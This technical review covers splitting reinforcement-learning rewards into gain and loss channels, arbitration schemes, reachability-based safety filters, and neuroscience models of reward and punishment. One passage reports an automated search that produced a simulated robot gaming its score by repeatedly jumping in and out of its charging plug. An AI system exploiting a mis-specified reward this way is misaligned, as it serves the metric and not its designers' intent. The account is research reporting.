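A known zero point can sometimes make up for a missing unit. If every action had some gain and some loss, the arbitrator could rank actions by gain per unit of loss. Multiplying either channel's values by 10 would leave this ranking unchanged. The rule would also meet the other conditions except universality, because it doesn't work for every possible set of values. But it doesn't maximise the total. It ranks a gain of 1 with a loss of 0.1 above a gain of 6 with a loss of 1.

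### Why the theorem doesn't apply to a divided reward

Arrow's theorem assumes that nobody can compare one voter's benefit with another's. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which applies welfare economics to systems that control several agents, notes that the economist Amartya Sen showed how the result changes when some comparisons are available. Whether such comparisons make sense for people is disputed. Arrow, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning".

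This difficulty doesn't arise when a designer splits a single reward into gain and loss channels. A gain of 1 and a loss of 1 cancel out because the original reward defines them that way. Scale invariance is then undesirable, because the arbitrator should take account of a tenfold increase in a fine. The theorem does apply when different programmers write the modules and each picks a convenient reward scale. It also applies to some extent when a designer invents a penalty, as van Seijen and colleagues did for ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, because the game's score doesn't determine how large the penalty should be.

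Channels also have to share a discount factor. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that when objectives discount the future at different rates, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can combine them consistently in general. Such a reward can exist when the discount factors are equal.

### Learning which module to obey

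Simpkins and Isbell wanted programmers to be able to reuse modules without adjusting their rewards. Their method, Arbi-Q, uses an arbitrator that learns by reinforcement which module to follow in each state, instead of combining the modules' values. At each step the arbitrator picks a module, and the agent takes the action to which that module assigns the highest value. The arbitrator then uses a separate reward for the agent as a whole to update its estimate of how well following that module works in that state. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas had called for such a "benevolent dictator" without specifying how it should choose.

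The test uses a 5 by 5 grid, where a bunny has to find food and avoid a wolf. The food module receives 1 for food and −0.1 for any other step. The wolf module receives −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for any other step. The arbitrator receives 1 for food, 0.5 for a safe step without food, and 0 for meeting the wolf.

Simpkins and Isbell compared Arbi-Q with GM-Sarsa, also known as Q-decomposition. The two methods scored similarly when the modules' rewards were on the same scale. They then multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, as if another programmer had written that module. GM-Sarsa settled at a lower score, while Arbi-Q did as well as before.

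Arbi-Q's robustness follows almost directly from its design. The arbitrator uses only each module's favourite action, which doesn't change when all of the module's rewards are multiplied by 10. For the same reason, Arbi-Q performed equally well whether its modules used Sarsa or Q-learning. The comparison also favoured Arbi-Q in one respect, because its arbitrator trained directly on the score the researchers used to judge both methods, and GM-Sarsa did not.

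In the original room, Arbi-Q would stop the agent from waiting, because neither channel values waiting highest. The gain channel's highest-valued action is grabbing and the loss channel's is leaving. Trained on the total reward, the arbitrator learns to follow the loss channel and leave. The hall is harder because the gain channel always values entering highest, while the loss channel values entering and exiting equally, at 0. The arbitrator can exit only if the loss channel's tie happens to be broken in favour of exiting. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge that the best action may not be any module's highest-valued one.

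The main drawback is that someone has to write a separate overall reward. It has to set how much food is worth compared with safety, which the modules' own rewards did not do. If the channels come from a single reward, that reward can be used instead, but then their scales already match. The arbitrator may also need the full state, which was Kropotov's reason for rejecting such a design. In the bunny's world, it would then need 31,250 estimates (15,625 states with two choices each), half as many as an undivided agent with four actions.

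*Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares an arbitrator that picks one module at a time with one that weights several. Some modules can be written rules instead of learners.

### Modules that compete for control

An earlier method has no central learner at all. In W-learning, which Humphrys, in *W-learning*, proposed in the 1990s, each module suggests its favourite action with a certain strength, and the robot takes the action with the greatest strength behind it. Whenever the robot follows another module, module $i$ moves its strength in that state towards

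$$Q_i(s,a_i)-\Big[r_i+\gamma\max_{b}Q_i(s',b)\Big]$$

Here $a_i$ is the action that module $i$ suggested, and $r_i$ and $s'$ are the reward and next state that followed the action taken. The difference measures how much the module lost because another action was taken. The leading module's strength stays fixed, so the lead changes only when another module's strength rises above it. The lead therefore eventually stops changing, and the final leader is most likely the module that would lose the most if its action were not taken.

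In the original room, leaving is 10 worse than grabbing for the gain channel, and grabbing is 12 worse than leaving for the loss channel, so the loss channel is stronger and the agent leaves. In the hall, exiting is 9 − 1 = 8 worse than entering for the gain channel, while entering appears no worse than exiting for the loss channel. The gain channel is stronger there, so the agent enters, then leaves with nothing and misses the 1 for exiting. The strengths are calculated from greedy values, so they repeat the greedy channels' error about what will happen after the next step.

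The strengths also depend on scale. Humphrys simulated a robot that carried food to a nest while avoiding predators, and tried 125 combinations of reward sizes for its three modules. The best forager had rewards of 0.7 for finding food, 0.1 for reaching the nest and 0.5 for escaping a predator. It collected 7.22 pieces of food and met 0.05 predators per 100 steps. Raising the predator reward from 0.5 to 0.7 eliminated encounters with predators but reduced the food collected to 0.37 pieces.

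In *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, Humphrys searched automatically for the combination of reward sizes that gave the whole robot's behaviour the highest score. The simulated robot had eight modules for jobs such as vacuuming, following strangers and putting out fires. At first the score included a point for each arrival at the charging plug, so the search found a robot that jumped in and out of the plug without stopping, earning 29.6 points per 100 steps. After Humphrys corrected the score, the best robot mixed its goals and earned 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for a handwritten program with strict priorities. In practice, W-learning thus needed an overall reward, as Arbi-Q does, and that reward was hard to get right.

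### Thresholds and growing penalties

A constant weight on losses defines a different reward, and joint-policy channels can learn the best policy for it. Designers sometimes want a non-linear combination instead, such as a limit on total losses or a penalty that grows faster than the losses. The combined value may then not satisfy the Bellman equation, even when every channel evaluates the joint policy correctly.

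Suppose the designer subtracts the square of the agent's total losses from its total gains, without discounting, and the agent is offered a gain of 5 with a loss of 2. If it has lost nothing so far, accepting is worth 5 − 4 = 1. If it has already lost 3, accepting raises the squared losses from 9 to 25 and is worth 5 − 16 = −11, so it should refuse. The right choice for the same offer therefore depends on past losses. The Bellman equation requires an objective that splits into a reward now and a value for later, and the square of a sum doesn't split that way.

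A threshold on loss causes a similar problem. Suppose the arbitrator picks the action with the highest gain value among those with a loss value of at least −12, and entering the room now costs a toll of 2. The room also offers the smaller prize. Once inside, the agent grabs, since a loss value of −12 is just within the limit. Joint-policy channels therefore give entering a gain value of 9 and a loss value of −2 + 0.9 × (−12) = −12.8. This is below the limit, so the agent exits for 1. Entering and taking the smaller prize would have had a gain value of 5.4 and a loss value of −2.9, well within the limit. Every value is accurate, but the arbitrator applies the limit separately in each state, so its later choice to grab stops it from entering at all.

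A limit on average losses can also allow actions that carry a small risk of disaster. An action with a 10% chance of losing 50 has a loss value of −5, so it passes a threshold of −6.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a general result of this kind. Roughly, an agent's goal for several rewards can be rewritten as one ordinary reward only if it amounts to a weighted sum of them. The paper shows that several goals from multi-objective reinforcement learning cannot be rewritten this way except in trivial cases. It compares the result to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from assumptions about rational choice. An agent can often pursue a non-linear goal if its state also records the relevant history, such as losses so far, but this makes the state larger.

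### When a greedy loss value is the right one

A greedy loss value measures how much harm the agent can still avoid from its current state. This is the quantity an arbitrator needs if the loss channel can take over whenever necessary.

Suppose that, in the original room, the arbitrator blocks every action with a greedy loss value below 0 and leaves the rest to the gain channel. This rules out grabbing, at −12, and waiting, at −1, so the agent leaves. The veto allows the agent to enter from the hall, because it can still avoid all harm after entering. A greedy gain channel would make it enter for a prize that the veto never lets it take. A gain channel that learns under the veto gives entering a value of 0, and the agent correctly exits. When each wait brought a gain of 0.5, adding the values of a greedy loss channel and a joint-policy gain channel kept the agent waiting. With the veto, the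 agent leaves in this case too.

The veto has to be strict for this to work. If the arbitrator allowed greedy loss values down to −5, it would allow waiting on every step, and the agent could lose 10 in total without crossing the limit.

Engineers use the same idea in safety filters based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for working out from which states a system can still avoid failure. Let $q(s)$ be the safety margin in state $s$, such as the distance to a wall, with zero or less meaning failure. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, define the best avoid value as

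$$V_A^{*}(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{t}q(s_t)$$

This is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it does everything possible to keep its margin large. When actions have predictable outcomes, it satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum in place of a sum:

$$V_A^{*}(s)=\min\Big\{q(s),\ \max_{a}V_A^{*}(s')\Big\}$$

A filter can let the gain channel act as long as the next state has a positive avoid value. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the best action for avoidance. Suppose a cart is four squares from a wall and moving at three squares per step, and it can change its speed by one before each move. If it brakes now, it moves two squares, then one, then none, and stops one square short of the wall. If it keeps its speed for one more step, it will be one square from the wall and unable to stop in time. The filter therefore makes it brake now, even though keeping its speed wouldn't cause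 a collision on this step.

The guarantee holds because the filter takes control, but it also depends on accurate values and an accurate model of how the system moves. Learning the values usually requires discounting, which can shift the boundary between safe and unsafe states. One standard form mixes the current margin into the estimate with weight $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the current margin is 4 and the best value of any next state is −1, failure is certain. But with $\gamma = 0.7$ the estimate is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × (−1) = 0.5, which looks safe. The error disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) derives a form of discounting that leaves the boundary in place, and tests it on problems that include a simulated car with an area to avoid.

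When outcomes are random, a probability must replace the guaranteed margin. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) shows that the probability of reaching a target within a fixed time, without first entering a forbidden area, equals the value of an ordinary additive reward. Standard algorithms can then learn this probability, because success and failure are evaluated in one calculation for the same policy.

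### Reaching a goal and staying safe afterwards

Many tasks require an agent to reach a goal and avoid harm. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes reach-avoid values, whose sign shows whether the agent can do both. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Hsu and colleagues tested this approach against the usual sum of costs. They argue that the reach-avoid value describes the task exactly, while a sum is only a proxy for reaching the goal safely and may reward the wrong behaviour in some environments.

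But a reach-avoid value ignores what happens once the agent has arrived. An aircraft could enter its target airspace on a course that makes a crash inevitable. Sharpless and colleagues therefore study a "reach-always-avoid" problem, in which the agent must also stay safe afterwards. Let $r(s)$ show how well state $s$ meets the goal, with positive numbers meaning success. The agent maximises the smaller of its best goal score and its worst safety margin:

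$$\min\Big\{\max_t r(s_t),\ \min_t q(s_t)\Big\}$$

They prove that an agent can solve this problem in two stages. It first learns the best avoid value, then solves a reach-avoid problem with a modified goal score:

$$\tilde r(s)=\min\big\{r(s),\,V_A^{*}(s)\big\}$$

Suppose one landing site has a goal score of 5 but an avoid value of −2, because the aircraft will crash after touching down there. Another has a goal score of 3 and an avoid value of 4. Their modified scores are −2 and 3, so the agent chooses the second site.

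The avoid value is a greedy loss value, but here it combines exactly with the goal score. Once the agent has reached its goal, it only has to avoid harm, so it can follow the best avoidance policy. Unlike the sum for waiting in the room, the modified score puts the prize and the escape in an order that one agent can follow.

The same principle works for two goals. When the agent reaches either goal, its score is the smaller of that goal's reward and the best reward it can still get from the other. If taking one reward ends the task, the agent can't get the other, so the other goal's remaining value and the combined score are both low. Summing greedy values hides this conflict, which is why an earlier agent got stuck between rewards of 10 and 6.

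These objectives are non-linear, so the right action can depend on the past. An agent that has already reached its goal should no longer take risks to reach it, even if it returns to the same state as before. Sharpless and colleagues add the best goal score and the worst safety margin so far to the state. For two goals, they add the best score so far for each. They prove that no further history would help. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) extends this kind of decomposition to problems with an adversary and applies it to drug dosing.

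The proofs assume each action has a predictable outcome. With random outcomes, the decomposition is only approximate, because the average of a maximum differs from the maximum of an average. Sharpless and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding noise to a simulated running robot. On the reach-always-avoid task, with noise up to a moderate level, their method's best success rate was 8 to 22% higher than the runner-up's. At the highest noise level, every method did equally badly.

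### Constrained learning with a cost estimate

Other methods keep the sum and adjust the weight automatically. In a constrained problem, the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit. PPO-Lag, one of the methods that Sharpless and colleagues used for comparison, turns this into a weighted sum. It learns separate value estimates for reward and cost, and improves the policy on

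$$\text{reward}-\lambda\times\text{cost}$$

The arbitrator raises the weight $\lambda$ when the policy's average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. The reward and cost estimates are both for the current policy, so they are joint-policy channels, and subtracting the weighted cost from the reward gives the correct value for that policy.

Suppose the agent starts in the room with the smaller prize available and a cost limit of 3. With a weight of 0, it grabs at a cost of 12, which exceeds the limit, so the weight rises. At a weight of 0.5, grabbing is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and taking the smaller prize is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. Waiting once and then taking the smaller prize is worth 5.4 − 0.5 × 1.9 = 4.45, so the agent takes the smaller prize at once. At the same weight, greedy estimates would make waiting look worth 8.5.

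The limit applies only to the average loss. The smaller prize brings a loss of 1, which is below the limit, so the weight falls again to about 0.36, where the two prizes are equally attractive. A policy that grabs the larger prize 18% of the time then has an average loss of 3 and meets the limit, although each grab still brings a loss of 12. A veto would rule out that loss, but a veto on any loss would also rule out the smaller prize.

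A weighted sum can also be the wrong objective even when the agent estimates it correctly. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) considers agents that must reach a goal safely at the lowest possible cost. It finds that combining these three aims in a weighted sum leads to policies that don't minimise the cost, and proposes a method based on reachability instead.

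Sharpless and colleagues compared their method with ten others, including several that adjust weights automatically, on simulated robots and an F-16 aircraft. Their method came first or second on every task. Most of the others often achieved one of the two objectives, but few reliably achieved both as the tasks became harder. The score was how often an agent met both thresholds, which their method trains for directly. The comparison therefore doesn't show that constrained methods would do worse in tasks where gains and losses add up over time.

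## Separate reward and punishment values in models of animals and people

Psychologists and neuroscientists also build agents with separate gain and loss channels, usually to explain behaviour or brain activity. These models may share the greedy channels' error, depending on the assumption about the next action built into each channel. The models differ in this assumption, but most of the experiments behind them can't reveal the difference.

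### What each model assumes about the next action

*Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (Wang and Uchibe, 2024) describes Split Q-learning as putting adjustable weights on immediate gains and losses and on the values learned from them. Different settings are meant to imitate different neurological and psychiatric conditions. If each channel keeps the maximum from ordinary Q-learning, both channels are greedy. An agent that sums greedy values waits in the original room across a wide range of weights on losses, so a simulated patient could get stuck because of the summing and not the condition. This could mislead a researcher who uses the model to study a disorder.

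*Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (Elfwing and Seymour, 2017) introduced MaxPain, an agent with a greedy gain channel and a loss channel that predicts the largest pain obtainable. The agent scales the two predictions before combining them.

Valence-partitioned reinforcement learning, which Sands and Kishida proposed, starts from a fact about dopamine neurons. These neurons fire only about four times a second at rest, so they have little room to signal the size of a loss by firing less. The model therefore adds a second system for losses. Liebenow, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders*, give the two prediction errors, which in this report's symbols are:

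$$\delta_{P}=r^{+}+\gamma_{P}V_{P}(s')-V_{P}(s),\qquad \delta_{N}=|r^{-}|+\gamma_{N}V_{N}(s')-V_{N}(s)$$

The overall value is $V_P-V_N$. Neither equation contains a maximum, and $s'$ is the state that the agent actually reaches, so these are joint-policy channels. Their difference is exact if the two discount factors are equal, but the model doesn't require them to be. Liebenow and colleagues suggest that the same idea could be applied to Q-learning, but simply adding a maximum over next actions to each system would change the model. The loss system stores losses as positive numbers, so its maximum would pick the most painful action, as in MaxPain.

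Anne Collins and Michael Frank's opponent actor learning (OpAL) model has two channels but only one set of value estimates. A single "critic" compares each outcome with its prediction, and the error adjusts a "Go" weight, which favours an action, and a "NoGo" weight, which opposes it. An outcome better than predicted raises the Go weight and lowers the NoGo weight. The agent scales each weight and chooses by the difference between them. The weights measure tendencies to act and don't predict future reward, so combining them can't give a wrong estimate of total reward. In a longer task, any assumption about the next action would have to come from the critic, which makes only one such assumption.

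Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, separate rewards by type, such as food and water. Each type $i$ has its own value $V_i$, and the animal weights these values by its current needs $m_i$:

$$V(s)=\sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

Each value is learned from the states the animal visits, so the sum is exact for the behaviour the animal followed while learning. When its needs change, the animal can reweight the values immediately. The new sum is generally still the value of the old behaviour under the new needs, although Millidge and colleagues describe it as the optimal value function for those needs.

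Suppose an animal has learned to leave the original room empty-handed, and hunger then doubles the weight on gains. Exiting the hall is now worth 2, while entering and grabbing is worth 0.9 × (20 − 12) = 7.2. But the stored gain and loss values for entering are both 0, so the animal exits. Something similar may have happened when Millidge and colleagues tested an agent on a grid of 36 squares, where the valuable object changed from time to time. The agent adapted much faster than one with a single value function, but it still needed some retraining after each change. They attribute this to limited experience, though values learned for outdated behaviour would have the same effect.

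| Model | Policy that the channels evaluate | Rule of combination | Is the sum consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split Q-learning | Each channel's own best, if it keeps the Q-learning maximum | Sum | Only if one policy is best for both |
| MaxPain | Best for gains, worst for losses | Scaled sum | Only if one policy is both |
| Valence-partitioned | The agent's actual behaviour | Gain value minus size of loss value | Yes, with equal discount factors |
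| OpAL | None, because the critic is shared | Scaled Go weight minus scaled NoGo weight | Doesn't apply |
| Reward Bases | The behaviour followed during learning | Sum weighted by needs | Yes, for that behaviour |

### MaxPain's excess caution

In the room with the smaller prize, a worst-case loss channel makes the agent exit when it would do better to enter. Entering is worth 4.5, because the agent can take the smaller prize on the next step, while exiting is worth 1. MaxPain's gain channel values entering at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and its loss channel values it at 0.9 × (−12) = −10.8. The sum is −1.8, so the agent exits. Summed greedy values instead overestimate entering, at 9. Both of MaxPain's channels happen to use the value of grabbing, so −1.8 is the correct value of entering and then grabbing, but the agent would take the smaller prize once inside.

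Scaling the loss values can help in one room and fail in another. With a weight of 0.7 on losses, the agent values entering at 9 − 7.56 = 1.44, so it enters and takes the smaller prize. If the room doesn't offer that prize, the same weight makes the agent enter and grab, for a net loss. No single weight works for both rooms, because the smaller prize brings neither the largest gain nor the largest loss, and adding it therefore changes neither channel's value for entering.

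There is a good reason for taking the worst case all the same. A greedy loss channel gives a value of 0 to any state from which the agent can still escape, so the effect of a penalty often reaches back only one step. In two small simulated tasks, Wang and Uchibe confirmed that penalties spread poorly through the states when the loss channel used a maximum. They also tried a range of operators between the two extremes:

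$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\Big[\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'}e^{\eta\,Q_{-}(s',a')}\Big]$$

A large positive $\eta$ gives the maximum, as in a greedy channel. A value near 0 gives the plain average, as in a random-policy channel, and a large negative value gives the minimum, as in MaxPain. For next actions with loss values of 0, −1 and −12, these settings give 0, −4.33 and −12. An agent about to take the smaller prize will lose 1, but the formula does not depend on which action the agent will take.

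In their 2026 method, Wang and Uchibe partly address this by giving each channel information about the other's policy. The gain channel's target becomes

$$r^{+}+\frac{\gamma}{\eta}\ln\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{avoid}}(a'\mid s')\,e^{\eta\,Q_{+}(s',a')}$$

where $\pi_{\text{avoid}}$ is the policy that avoids losses. The loss channel uses the gain-seeking policy in the same way. When $\eta$ is small, the gain channel calculates roughly what it would receive if the loss-avoiding policy chose the next action. When $\eta$ is large, its own best action dominates, as in a greedy channel. In a grid maze, lowering $\eta$ made the gain-seeking policy steadily more cautious.

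Simulated robots in three mazes had more stable collision rates with this method than with the earlier one, and their routes were about as efficient. But these robots used an $\eta$ of 1,000, and Wang and Uchibe made each companion policy 60% random to keep learning stable. With five actions, say, every action would then have a probability of at least 0.12. The gain target could fall below the greedy one by at most $\ln(1/0.12)/1000$, or about 0.002, whereas reaching the goal was worth 5. The gain channel was still almost greedy and the loss channel almost worst-case, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the coupling.

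Excess caution may also be justified while an animal is still learning. Elfwing and Seymour found that MaxPain made early exploration much safer in a grid world and in a task of driving a car up a hill. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (2025) points out that later gains can't make up for early losses that kill the animal. Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, discuss worst-case learning as one of several ways to build safety into an agent's objective. But MaxPain's value for entering the room stays at −1.8 however much the agent learns, so this caution doesn't fade once the danger is well known.

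### Why one-step choices cannot separate the models

Summing is exact in a one-step task because the values don't depend on any assumption about later actions. If the task were a single choice between grabbing, taking the smaller prize and leaving, the learned values would sum to −2, 5 and 0 whether the channels were greedy, joint-policy, random-policy or worst-case. A researcher could fit any of these models to the data equally well.

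*Neural Correlates of Temporal Credit Assignment in the Parietal Lobe* (2014) notes that decision studies had largely used single actions with separate feedback on each one, while natural goals typically require sequences of actions. The basic learning rule in *Anatomical dissociation of intracerebral signals for reward and punishment prediction errors* changes an action's value in proportion to the difference between the observed and expected outcomes, and has no term for a next state. That paper also reviews evidence that reward and punishment errors arise in different brain regions. Such evidence suggests that the brain has separate channels, but it does not show which later actions each channel's values depend on.

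The experiments that Reward Bases explains have the same limitation. In one, rats learned that one lever signalled sugar and another signalled unpleasantly salty water. After an injection that mimicked severe salt deprivation, they immediately approached the salt lever, although salt had never been rewarding for them. This is strong evidence that animals can reweight separate values. But the salt or sugar came regardless of what the rat did, so every kind of channel would have learned the same values. When Millidge and colleagues simulated a monkey choosing between juice and banana, they left out the next-state term because the task lasted a single step.

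A longer task isn't enough to show what the channels bootstrap on if they agree on the later steps, or if something else could explain the result. Sharp, Russek and colleagues (2022), in *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, found that people keep trying to avoid punishment in a task with several goals. A weight on losses that falls slowly could produce this persistence regardless of what the channels bootstrap on.

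### A task that would separate them

A suitable task needs at least two choices in a row, with gains and losses favouring different actions at the second. The hall and the room would do. Participants would see gains and losses as separate amounts, and each trial would have a 10% chance of ending after every move, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. After enough practice for their values to settle, they would face three versions of the room. All three allow leaving and waiting:

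| What the room offers | Greedy | Joint-policy | Random-policy | MaxPain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large prize with fine | Enter, then wait | Exit | Exit | Exit |
| Large prize with fine, smaller prize | Enter, then wait | Enter, then take smaller prize | Exit | Exit |
| Large prize without fine | Enter, then grab | Enter, then grab | Enter, then grab | Exit |

Each kind of channel predicts a different pattern across the three rooms. MaxPain exits even from the last room because its loss value is calculated as if the agent will wait forever, for a loss of 10. This loss cancels out the prize, so entering gets a value of 0.

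Hardly anyone would wait forever, so a practical test should look for smaller effects. In the first version of the room, an experimenter could reduce the prize from 10 to 5 and the fine from 12 to 7. The net value of grabbing would stay at −2 and the joint-policy value of waiting at −1, but the greedy sum for waiting would fall from 8 to 3.5. If people acted on summed greedy values, they would wait more often when the prize and fine were larger. They might also hesitate more over larger amounts because they felt torn. The hall provides a check on this, since with greedy channels a larger prize should also make people more willing to enter, however large the fine.

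This test could count against greedy channels, but it couldn't show that people have two channels. Joint-policy channels that share a discount factor and a step size make exactly the same choices as a single learner, and so would someone who planned ahead. Recordings of brain activity might settle that question. Liebenow and colleagues simulate a bell that precedes both a reward and a punishment. Once a single learner knows what to expect, the two cancel out and the bell produces no error, whereas separate systems would each still respond to it. *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring* suggests that keeping both values is useful because their difference shows which option is better and their combined size shows how much is at stake.

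### People walking among targets and obstacles

The best-known multi-step evidence comes from people walking through a virtual room. In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) analysed how 25 volunteers wearing headsets crossed a space of 8.5 by 7.3 metres. The room contained 12 targets, 12 obstacles and a path to the exit. Participants were always told to follow the path, and sometimes also to collect targets, avoid obstacles or do both. Each person walked four times under each set of instructions, with a new layout every time.

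The model has one module each for the path, the targets and the obstacles. For an object $d$ steps away after the next move, the value is

$$Q=r\,\gamma^{d}$$

where each module has its own reward $r$ and discount factor $\gamma$. The model adds up the values of all the objects for each of 16 walking directions. Zhang and colleagues estimated the rewards and discount factors from three of a person's walks and used them to predict the fourth. The table gives the average angle between the predicted and actual directions. A random direction would be off by 90 degrees on average.

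| Model | Path only | Path and obstacles | Path and targets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules with fitted discount factors | 17.9° | 27.4° | 27.0° | 27.7° |
| Modules with a discount factor of 0.99 | 18.2° | 27.6° | 28.6° | 31.6° |
| Modules with a discount factor of 0.1 | 31.7° | 39.4° | 36.2° | 41.4° |
| Undivided model | 53.9° | 53.4° | 59.9° | 51.1° |

The modules also transferred well between tasks. Zhang and colleagues used the two tasks with only one kind of object to predict that obstacles would have a relative weight of 0.415 in the task where people had to do everything at once. The weight fitted directly to that task was 0.422.

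The value formula assumes that the person walks straight to the object. This is the greedy assumption for a target, but for an obstacle it is close to MaxPain's, because the value includes a collision that the person could easily avoid. If an obstacle is one step away after the next move, the fitted model gives it a value of about −0.42 × 0.68 = −0.29, whereas a greedy loss channel would give 0 because the person can still turn. The modules also have different discount factors, about 0.77 for targets, 0.68 for obstacles and 0.94 for the path. The sum is therefore not the value of any single policy.

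It can still predict steps well, because most of these decisions are local. An obstacle five steps away, or nearly 3 metres, has only 14% of its full weight. Objects disappear on contact, so there is no point in staying near a target, and the model has no option to stand still. The task also has no steady danger like the one in the room. A sum of simple modules described walking far better than the undivided model that Zhang and colleagues tried, which had to learn a very large number of states from little data. They didn't test joint-policy modules, so the results don't show which later actions people assume.

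The method builds on work by Constantin Rothkopf and Dana Ballard, who first showed how to infer the rewards of separate modules from behaviour, using a simulated walker. They had earlier studied how modules could learn their rewards when the agent receives only a total. Their solution estimates each active module's share by subtracting the other active modules' estimated shares from the total. A single total doesn't determine the shares, since a reward of 5 could be a gain of 6 and a loss of 1 or a gain of 10 and a loss of 5. But if the gain module is active alone on another occasion and receives 6, the loss module's share must be −1. Varied combinations of tasks therefore make learning easier. This method divides the immediate reward, but each module's estimate of future rewards still depends on an assumption about the next action.

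### Agents with a separate learner for each need

The strongest results in favour of summing come from simulated agents with several bodily needs. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, placed an agent in a grid with four resources, one for each need. The level of each need started at 0.5, had a target of 5 and fell by 0.004 on every step. The agent could raise a level by moving to squares rich in the matching resource. One version of the agent was a deep Q-network that learned from a single combined reward. The other had a separate Q-network for each need and summed their action values. Both versions had about 1.09 million parameters and learned over 30,000 steps.

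The modular agent needed almost no deliberate exploration. The single network did better when it started with a long period of random actions, up to 10,000 steps, but the modular agent did as well or better with just one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module explores whenever another module decides where to go. The modular agent also reached stable levels sooner. Halfway through training, the researchers fixed one need at 20, a level new to both agents. The modular agent kept the other three needs under control, while the single network lost control of them and didn't clearly recover. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) later connected such results with the old idea that a person consists of "multiple selves".

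These modules appear to be greedy, since each is a standard deep Q-network trained on its own reward. Their success doesn't contradict the inequality for control, which compares summed values with the best possible ones after learning has finished. Dulberg and colleagues compared two imperfect learners with limited experience, and a learner with a biased target can perform better if that target is easier to learn or leads to better exploration. The task also kept the bias small. With a discount factor of 0.5, which the researchers chose because it suited the single network, a conflict five steps away has only 3% of its full effect. An agent that lingers between two resources also gets hungrier and thirstier, so its values keep changing and may eventually push it out of an attractor.

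The two agents weren't learning from the same total either. Each module's reward was the fall in its own squared deviation from the target. The single network's reward was the fall in

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_i |h_i^{*}-h_i|^4}$$

where $h_i$ is the level of need $i$ and $h_i^{*}$ is its target. This matters most in the test with the fixed need. If three needs are on target and the fourth is off by 1, correcting it earns a reward of 1. But a need fixed at 20 is off by 15, and if it stays in the formula, the same correction earns only $\sqrt{15^4+1}-15^2$, or about 0.002. The module for that need would still earn 1. Some of the modular agent's robustness may therefore come from the way the reward was defined.

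A useful follow-up would give the modules joint-policy targets and change nothing else. If their values were stored in a table covering every state, the modules would behave exactly like a single learner with the same total reward, so any advantage in exploration would disappear. The outcome is harder to predict with neural networks. If the advantage did disappear, it probably came from the same overoptimism about conflicting goals that keeps the greedy agent waiting in the room.
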